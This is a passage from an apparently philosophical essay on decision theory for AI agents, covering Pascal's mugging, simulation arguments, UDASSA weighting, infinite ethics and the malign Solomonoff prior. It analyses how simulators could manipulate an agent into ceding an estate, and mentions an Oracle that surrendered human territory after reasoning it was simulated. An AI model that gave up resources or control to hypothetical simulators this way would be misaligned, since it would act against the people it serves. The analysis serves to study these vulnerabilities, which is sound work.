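The rule could be disastrous for the agent with the estate. If there are a million copies of the agent, its credence that it is in base reality is about one in a million, far below Buffon's threshold. If it treated this as zero, it would hand over an estate worth 10¹² units for a reward of 1. A simulator could control any agent that follows the rule by running enough copies to push its credence in base reality below the threshold. To avoid this, the agent would have to apply the threshold only to claims about what the world is like, not to claims about where in the world it is.

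### Reckless, timid or inconsistent

The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have argued that every way of valuing uncertain prospects has a serious fault. They imagine that somebody on their deathbed has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years but works with a probability of only 0.999. This seems a good trade. He then offers a hundred years with a probability of 0.999², and continues in the same way. After 50,000 trades, the ticket is good for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, but the chance that it works is 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 2 in 10²², so the person will almost certainly die that night.

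Someone who thinks every trade was an improvement, and therefore that the last ticket is better than the first, is reckless. Someone who refuses one of the trades is timid, because they turn down a gain ten times as large to avoid a tiny extra risk. Beckstead and Thomas show that anyone who follows a timid theory must at some point refuse even arbitrarily large gains. The remaining option is to say that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first. This breaks transitivity, the rule that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

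An agent with unbounded utility is reckless, and one with bounded utility is timid. The leverage penalty does not change this, because it affects what probabilities the agent assigns, while the trilemma concerns what the agent should do given those probabilities. A reckless agent that applied the penalty would still accept the last ticket if the ticket really had those odds, but it would hardly ever believe that anyone was offering it one. If the penalty can be justified, combining it with recklessness may be the most attractive option for an agent that wants to remain scope-sensitive.

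Hayden Wilkinson argues that recklessness, which he calls fanaticism, is less bad than the alternatives. He compares donating $2,000 for bednets that would save one life with donating it to research that has a minuscule chance of letting minds survive almost indefinitely in a distant future. Most people would choose the bednets, but Wilkinson shows that anyone who always refuses long shots like the research must either reject trades that seem plainly good or be absurdly sensitive to tiny differences in probability. Their choices may also depend on remote events they cannot affect, such as what happened in ancient India.

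The bounded function above illustrates the last problem. Suppose the agent must choose between saving 100,000 lives for certain and a one-in-a-million chance of saving 10¹². If nobody else exists, the certain option is worth about 10⁻⁵ and the gamble about 10⁻⁶, so the agent chooses the certain option. Now suppose that 10¹⁵ people already live happily in a distant galaxy, and the agent's utility depends on the total. Its utility is now almost proportional to the number of lives over the relevant range, so the gamble is worth about ten times as much as the certain option. The agent would therefore need to know how many people live in distant galaxies before it could decide whom to help.

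These are good reasons to think that any way of avoiding fanaticism has drawbacks, but they do not make paying the mugger more reasonable. Wilkinson's argument applies to probabilities that the agent has estimated correctly. Someone with no experience of beings who control universes has little reason to trust an estimate of 10⁻³⁰ over one of 10⁻³⁰⁰, and with an unbounded utility function the decision can depend on that difference.

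### Must a rational agent maximise expected value?

*Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) rejects the standard argument that anyone who does not maximise expected utility can be led through a series of trades to a certain loss, and that a sufficiently capable AI would therefore learn to maximise it. If the argument worked, an agent that refuses the mugger might be open to this other kind of exploitation. An agent acts as if it maximises expected utility if its preferences satisfy four axioms: completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. Money-pump arguments, which use such trades, exist for the first three, but nobody has produced one for continuity.

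Continuity requires that if an agent prefers A to B and B to C, then some risk of C is small enough to accept for the sake of getting A instead of B. An agent that violates it might pay a penny to remove a 10% risk of C, and also to remove a 0.01% risk or any smaller one. Bales calls this "quasi-exploitation", because the agent gets something for its penny each time. His example is an AI that assigns infinite disvalue to the suffering of infinitely many people and would pay a fixed amount to avoid any chance of it.

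He doubts that an adversary could easily profit from such an AI. If somebody promised it infinite value for £100, it would have to consider whether paying was the best way to pursue infinite value with £100, and it probably would not be. The same answer works against muggers who promise finite payoffs, since a stranger in an alley is unlikely to be the most promising route to 3↑↑↑↑3 lives. But the AI would then spend its £100, and everything else it had, on whatever route was slightly more promising, and would still neglect every ordinary good.

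Bales also thinks that immunity to money pumps is worth less than it seems. Many company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclical preferences, and the companies survive. To use a money pump, somebody must know the agent's preferences and be able to offer the right trades. It is usually easier to take advantage of an agent in other ways, such as feeding it false information, as Bostrom's mugger does. Pascal could satisfy all four axioms and still lose his wallet every night. This would not count as exploitation in the technical sense, because there would always be a tiny chance that the mugger would keep his word.

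Unbounded utility can create money pumps. Suppose an agent owns a St Petersburg gamble, which pays 2 units with probability ½, 4 with probability ¼, and so on, and so has infinite expected value. Any prize the agent wins is finite, so it will trade the prize, plus a fee, for a new gamble of the same kind. It can foresee that it will pay this fee however the first gamble turns out, although it could have started with the second gamble and kept the money. A reader of *Pascal's Mugging* cited a related proof by the philosopher Vann McGee that anyone who has unbounded utilities and thinks there are infinitely many possible states of the world will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose.

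Bales considers only finite sequences of choices among prospects with finitely many outcomes, where this problem does not arise. In that setting, an agent that values lives in proportion to their number satisfies all four axioms, and so does one that values n lives at n / (n + 10¹⁰). Neither is open to a money pump, but only the first pays the mugger.

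## Choosing weights when the universe may be infinite

Until now, the agent with the estate has known that it has a million simulated copies for each instance in base reality. An infinite universe could contain infinitely many of both, and the ratio would then depend on the order in which the agent counts them. If it lists one unsimulated instance, then a million simulated ones, and repeats this forever, the simulated share approaches 0.999999. The agent could instead list all the same instances with a million unsimulated ones before each simulated one, and the share would approach 0.000001.

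Adding up the stakes fails too. Ceding gains 1 unit in infinitely many simulations and loses 10¹² units in infinitely many base realities, and infinity minus infinity has no definite value. In *On infinite ethics*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines infinitely many people with a welfare of 2 and infinitely many with a welfare of −1. If they are added in the repeating order 2, −1, −1, the total swings between 0 and 2 forever. If the repeating order is 2, −1, the total grows without limit, and if it is 2, −1, −1, −1, the total falls without limit.

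Bostrom (2011) calls a related problem "infinitarian paralysis" in *Infinite Ethics*. If the universe already contains infinite good and infinite bad, no finite change affects either total, so a theory that ranks actions by the total gives no reason to prefer preventing an atrocity to causing one. The problem arises even for someone who gives an infinite universe only a small probability. Carlsmith suggests counting only the difference an action makes. That works for someone whose actions have finite effects, but an agent that counts infinitely many correlated copies makes an infinite difference whenever it chooses.

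Another approach compares the value inside a region of space as the region grows. Carlsmith objects that, on this approach, pulling an infinite line of happy planets an inch closer together would be good enough to justify adding any finite number of hellish ones, even though nobody on the happy planets would notice. The approach is also little help to the agent in dealing with distant simulators, because a region that grows outward from the agent never reaches another universe.

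The usual remedy is a measure, which gives each world and moment a weight so that the weights add up to a finite total. Any measure must give some copies more weight than others, because infinitely many equal weights add up to zero or infinity. Matolcsi thinks people who believe in a single finite world need something similar, because they can imagine infinitely many hypotheses about it. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella can imagine that a hippo will drink all the rain, or that a giraffe will, and so on without end, so they cannot decide by counting the hypotheses on which it stays dry.

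### Weighting by description length

The best-known measure in these discussions is UDASSA, which stands for "Universal Distribution plus Absolute Self-Selection Assumption". Wei Dai proposed it on a mailing list in the late 1990s and has since rejected it. It extends the Solomonoff prior from sequences of data to moments of experience. In its simplest form,

weight of a moment = 2^−(w + p)

where w is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the moment's world, and p is the length of the shortest pointer that picks out the moment within it. If the world takes 1,000 bits and the pointer takes 300, the moment has a weight of 2⁻¹³⁰⁰. A moment in the same world with a 310-bit pointer has 1/1,024 as much.

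The pointer matters because weights on worlds alone might not give a finite total. A universe with n-bit laws would have a weight of 2⁻ⁿ but could contain far more than 2ⁿ planets. With the pointer, most of those planets get less weight because they take many bits to single out.

For the total to be finite, each program and pointer must also indicate where it ends. Otherwise there would be 2ⁿ pointers of length n, each with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, and every length would add 1 to the total. *On infinite ethics* overlooks this in an example where an infinite line of rooms has the weights ¼, ¼, ⅛, ⅛, 1/16 and so on, according to the number of binary digits on the door. It says that these weights add up to 1, but there are four rooms with three digits and eight with four, so each further length adds ¼. Weights of ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, halving with every room, do add up to 1.

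A finite total also limits what Pascal's mugger can promise. Matolcsi argues that eating an ice cream already takes up a small but non-negligible share of all measure, so nobody can offer him something 3↑↑↑3 times as good. The argument requires a limit on how good a moment can be, because if the value of successive moments grew as fast as their weights shrank, the sum would be infinite.

### The estate by measure

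Suppose each simulated copy takes 20 more bits to specify than the instance in base reality, so that it has 2⁻²⁰, or 1/1,048,576, of that instance's weight. The million copies together then have about 0.95 times the weight of the base instance. The agent's credence that it is in a simulation is therefore 0.95 / 1.95, or about 0.49, compared with 0.999999 from counting.

The effect of running more copies depends on how the shortest descriptions point to them. If the simulator keeps a million copies in one computer that is as easy to point to as the base instance, the shortest description of a copy might be the computer's location followed by the copy's number, which takes about twenty bits. Running ten times as many copies would then add about 3.3 bits to each description, and their total weight would stay the same. But if every copy had its own address, no longer than that of the base instance,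 the copies would count in full.

A simulator can also gain weight without running more copies, by putting a single copy somewhere easy to describe, as in Christiano's version of the malign-prior argument. If that copy's description is 20 bits shorter than the base instance's, the copy weighs as much as 1,048,576 base instances, and the agent's credence that it is in a simulation returns to 0.999999.

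To decide about the estate, the agent also has to weight the stakes. The relevant weight is that of the place where the value ends up. If the simulator rewards each copy where the copy is, and k is the number of extra bits its description takes, the agent should cede when

N × 2⁻ᵏ × s > B

where N is the number of copies, s is the reward for each, and B is the value of the estate. The table assumes that the estate's benefits are as easy to point to as the base instance.

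| Copies | Extra bits for each copy | Combined weight (base instance = 1) | Credence of being simulated | Reward each copy must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 1,000,000 | 0.999999 | 1,000,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 0.95 | 0.49 | 1.05 × 10¹² |
| 1,000,000 | 40 | 9 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0000009 | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ |
| 1 | −20 | 1,048,576 | 0.999999 | 953,674 |

In the last row, the simulator obtains an estate worth 10¹² units by giving rewards that total less than a million units. When every unit counted equally, the rewards had to total more than 10¹², however the simulator divided them. Threats become easier in the same way, because harm also weighs more in an easily described place.

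If the simulator instead delivers the reward in an ordinary part of its universe, the agent will still be nearly certain that it is in a simulation, but it will give the reward only the weight of an ordinary place, however convenient the copy's location. Stake weighting therefore protects the agent when the simulator can only raise that credence, but not when it can also deliver the reward somewhere easy to describe.

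### Obelisks and written worlds

The agent could use the same trick. Matolcsi imagines a civilisation that builds the largest golden obelisk in the universe. Its location then has a short description, "next to the largest golden obelisk", so a party around it has much more weight than an equally good party elsewhere. Suppose the agent spends half its estate on an obelisk that shortens the description of the rest by two bits. The remaining 5 × 10¹¹ units count four times as much, so they are worth 2 × 10¹², twice the value of the original estate.

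Other civilisations would have the same incentive. At first, they might all gain by taking weight from lifeless rock, but Matolcsi expects the competition to become almost zero-sum quite soon. Acausal agreements could limit it, though some civilisations would break them. Matolcsi's obelisk is a joke, and he guesses that real competitors would do something like calculate very late digits of π, which is easy to describe but takes enormous resources.

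A friend of his who accepted this kind of weighting said that creating the hottest object in the known universe had been a great benefit to our souls. In the comments on *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case*, one reader pointed out that some cosmic rays have at least 100,000 times the energy of particles in the Large Hadron Collider. Another argued that even setting a real record would not have given people extra weight from that moment on, because a description of an earlier moment can refer to a later event, so they would have had the weight all along.

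Matolcsi's other example involves no competitors. Mathematicians design a world with infinite time and resources, and people who want to live there add scans of their brains to the program that describes it. The program is so long that its world has a negligible weight, and nobody can run it in a universe with finite resources. The people print the program and spread copies throughout the galaxies. This gives their world a substantial weight because it now has a much shorter description, which is to generate our universe, find the most common piece of text in it, and run that text as a program.

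If this works, a simulator could give the agent a reward it owes in the same way. It could write down a program for a world in which the agent receives the reward, put the text somewhere easy to find, and never run the program. An agent that applied the theory strictly would have to count this as receiving the reward.

Matolcsi calls the written world "very silly" and is suspicious of any theory that implies he should put his resources into obelisks. The theory also gives more weight to convenient locations in finite worlds. If weights halve with each room, moving four happy people from rooms 100 to 103 into rooms 0 to 3 makes their happiness count about 10³⁰ times as much, even if nobody else exists. One happy person in the first room would exactly offset infinitely many equally unhappy people, one in each of the remaining rooms.

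### Which programming language?

Description lengths also depend on the language used. In *Probabilities are not the right concept*, Matolcsi imagines a friend who says there is a 50% chance that Bigfoot is in the next room. A universal Turing machine is an idealised computer that can run any program. On a convoluted one whose designer has built Bigfoot into the language, "the laws of physics, plus Bigfoot next door at this moment" is a very short program.

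The usual reply is that one universal machine can imitate another with a translating program of fixed length. The choice of machine therefore changes every weight by at most a fixed factor, and with enough evidence, predictions made on different machines converge. But Matolcsi has to decide now whether to go into the next room, and the agent with the estate has to decide now too. In the table, changing a copy's description by 20 bits changed its credence from 0.999999 to 0.49, and a translating program could easily be longer than 20 bits.

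Even with an agreed language, nobody knows what the shortest descriptions are. A reader of *Probabilities are not the right concept* doubted that the shortest program for someone's observations would consist of a world and a pointer. There are so many possible programs that the shortest one may work in a way nobody would think of or understand. Some defenders of UDASSA nevertheless draw specific conclusions from it. One such conclusion is that a mind running on a computer two atoms thick counts twice as much as the same mind on a computer one atom thick, because there are twice as many ways to point to it. A simulator could then increase a copy's weight by using thicker wires. But this assumes that the shortest pointers identify layers of atoms. If they identify whole computers, thickness may make no difference.

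### Boltzmann brains

UDASSA's most impressive success seemed to be its handling of Boltzmann brains. Many scientists expect the universe to end in heat death, a state in which its matter drifts without order. Very rarely, drifting atoms would by chance form a working brain with false memories. If the heat death lasts forever, there will be infinitely many such brains, and if we go by counting, anyone who seems to be an ordinary person is almost certainly one of them.

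Under UDASSA, the number of these brains no longer matters by itself. A particular brain would emerge only after an immense number of fluctuations, and specifying when it emerges takes roughly as many bits as the brain has atoms, or about 10²⁶. Even combined, all the brains with descriptions that long have negligible weight.

A reader found a shorter description of the Boltzmann brain. It could consist of a pointer to the ordinary person followed by "now find the first exact match in the heat death". The addition might take only 20 bits, which would give the brain about a millionth of the person's weight, the same as each simulated copy in the second row of the table. Matolcsi accepted the correction but thought the paradox was still largely resolved, because a person can do very little for a Boltzmann brain and such a small weight will hardly ever affect a decision. He still found it unreasonable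 to give the brain even that much weight because of such a description.

The reader also worried about the choice of language. In some languages, the pointer to the Boltzmann brain would be the shorter one. Observations could never correct this, because both pointers pick out someone who has seen exactly the same things.

Matolcsi prefers a version of UDASSA in which short programs describe probability distributions, from which a moment is drawn at random. He adopted it to solve a different problem. If quantum events split the world into branches, each random outcome lengthens the pointer to a particular branch. The simple version of UDASSA therefore implies that we probably live in a branch whose history looks random but follows a short rule. In the revised version, "choose a branch according to the usual quantum probabilities" is itself a short program, so people should not be surprised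 to find themselves in a branch that takes many bits to specify.

The revised version deals with Boltzmann brains differently. One simple distribution might cover the universe's first 100 billion years evenly, and another its first 3↑↑↑3 years. The longer one would put almost all its weight on Boltzmann brains, but nearly all of them would experience chaotic noise. Someone who sees an orderly world therefore has overwhelming evidence for the shorter distribution. The obelisk race would continue under this revision, because moments with short descriptions still have far more weight than others.

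### Penalising long computations

Another reader suggested the speed prior, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber devised. As Matolcsi understands it, this prior adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, so doubling the running time reduces the program's weight as much as adding one bit to its length.

Matolcsi doubts that this penalty would stop anyone from building obelisks. Aliens who lived when the universe was half its present age would have a one-bit advantage over us, but we could overcome it by building a bigger obelisk. The penalty also wouldn't prevent people from summoning a world by writing it down, because the program already contains their scanned brains, and their new lives could begin as soon as it ran. The reader replied that a computer might have to run the universe into the very distant future to find the largest obelisk. Matolcsi answered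 that reaching any human being already requires simulating more than 13 billion years of history. If the penalty were much stronger than he thought, it would favour absurd hypotheses in which the world began yesterday.

The reader is partly right, because running a universe for 10¹⁰⁰ years instead of 10¹⁰ would add about 300 bits, which could cancel the benefit of using a famous landmark. But a pointer could avoid most of that penalty by specifying the largest obelisk in the first 20 billion years, which takes only a few more bits.

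The speed prior seems to help with Boltzmann brains, although Matolcsi thought it would not solve any of these problems. The reader's short pointer is an instruction to search the heat death for a matching brain. That search would take about 2^(10²⁶) steps, so the logarithm of the running time would add about 10²⁶ bits.

It does much less to hinder simulators. If a computer has to run a thousand times as long to reach a simulated copy as to reach the original, the copy loses only about 10 bits. The simulator could make up for this with a thousand times as many copies, if their weights are summed, or with an address 10 bits shorter.

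### Algorithmic idealism

In *Algorithmic idealism*, the physicist Müller (2024) starts with what an agent should expect to experience next, rather than with a list of the places where it might be. On his view, an agent at any moment is its "self state", an abstract pattern of information. An ordinary brain and a Boltzmann brain may both contain this pattern, but the agent is not one rather than the other. The probability of each possible next state is the one a universal method of induction would assign by extending the regularities in the present state. In Müller's preliminary mathematical model, the state is a string of bits, and Solomonoff induction gives the probability of the next bit.

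Müller concludes that an agent should never bet on being a Boltzmann brain, however many there are. The memories of someone who has lived on a planet contain many regularities, and by induction an agent with those memories should expect the regularities to continue. It should therefore not expect to disintegrate or see chaotic radiation, even though a Boltzmann brain with the same memories soon will.

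Müller treats simulations similarly. Even if simulated people vastly outnumber others, it does not follow that any given person is probably simulated. His example is the Moon vanishing and a laughing creature appearing in its place to announce that it created the world. Induction makes this less likely than an ordinary evening, however many simulations it happens in. Müller thinks there is no fact about whether someone is in base reality or in a perfectly accurate simulation of it, because the self state is the same in both, so he does not conclude that we are in base reality.

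His approach also limits the problem of language by restricting the model to predictions that hold for every universal machine of the relevant kind. This removes the arbitrary choice of machine but leaves some questions without a precise answer.

On Müller's theory, the number of copies is irrelevant, so the Oracle that surrendered human territory should not have changed its forecast just because millions of simulations contained it. But the Oracle could still be vulnerable to simulators, because the theory's predictions depend on which programs are short. According to the malign-prior argument, a universal method of induction may predict the simulators' interference if a program describing their universe is short enough.

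It also gives little guidance on what to do with the estate. An agent that cares about the lives its choice affects has to consider them even if it will never experience the results. To compare a loss in one place with a gain in another, it still needs weights for both.

### Is the measure found or chosen?

In the 2024 comments on *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case*, Richard Ngo objected that calculating expected values still requires a prior over worlds. Matolcsi replied that simulations could not hack expected values. He thought it plausible that the multiverse has an objective measure of "realness" that people might be able to discover. If the agent knew that measure, an easily made simulation would count for little and a valuable reward would count for a lot. Ngo did not think such an objective measure existed. In his view, people choose a prior much as they choose their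 ethics, and can then bargain with beings who have chosen differently. The choice would not be completely arbitrary, because mathematical facts make some priors more natural than others. He admitted that this did not explain why expecting something to happen feels so real. Another reader doubted that any coherent measure exists in the most general case, which would undermine expected values as well as probabilities.

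By 2026, Matolcsi had moved most of the way to Ngo's position. He no longer believed in "reality fluid", which UDASSA's supporters say some moments have more of than others. If one side of a room had very little of it, nobody who walked across would notice. The only possible evidence about it is that one exists at this particular moment, and he thinks even this is unreliable. Perhaps most of the reality is in seven-dimensional worlds whose inhabitants are interested in three-dimensional ones and run many simulations like ours. Our existence would then reflect their interests rather than how reality is actually distributed.

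The weights could instead express how much an agent cares about each world and moment. Scott Garrabrant, for example, says he cares more about simple universes. Matolcsi prefers this to reality fluid, but he doesn't feel that simplicity deserves so much of his concern. He says he could just as well rank universes by how dramatic they are, and give half his concern to the most dramatic one, a quarter to the next, and so on. In *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities*, he settled on a framework he calls Optimization with Subjective Allocation of Care.

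The two views have different implications for manipulation. If the measure is an objective fact, the agent can be wrong about it. Suppose it weights by description length and accepts the offer in the last row of the table, giving up 10¹² units for slightly under a million. This is a good trade if description length is the true measure. But if a unit really counts the same in both places, the agent has lost almost everything and done as badly as any agent that went by raw probabilities. It could not find out by observation which had happened. Expected values calculated with the wrong measure can therefore be hacked, even if those calculated with the right one cannot.

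If the agent chooses its weights, it cannot make that mistake, since there is no true measure for it to get wrong. It can also close the loophole by refusing to give a simulation extra weight for being next to an obelisk. Matolcsi similarly says that he doesn't care much more about a universe because somebody has plastered its equation around the galaxies, and that he can exclude such cases even if no precise formula captures them.

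An agent with this freedom to exclude anything it finds silly can also exclude anything inconvenient. It could make itself impossible to capture by giving every simulation a weight of zero, but it would then ignore billions of simulated people whose lives depended on its choice. Critics say that weighting by description length already does something like this. A person in a hard-to-describe place suffers just as much as anyone else, so caring less about them because of their location looks like prejudice.

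Choosing weights would not prevent simulators from influencing the agent either. A simulator could work out what the agent cared about and supply it. If the agent gave the most weight to dramatic worlds, the simulator could put the reward in a dramatic one. The agent would then get what it wanted, which is what Matolcsi means by a fair deal.

The weights also affect which trades are possible. When the paperclip maker and the staple maker counted both universes equally, and were equally good at making both products, they had no reason to trade. Suppose instead that each cares ten times as much about a unit of its product in the other's universe as about one in its own. The paperclip maker will give up material for 10¹² paperclips at home in exchange for slightly more than 10¹¹ abroad, and the staple maker will gladly accept. But if each cares ten times as much about its own universe, the paperclip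 maker will demand more than 10¹³ paperclips abroad for the same material, while the staple maker will give up at most enough material for 10¹¹ staples, so they will not trade.
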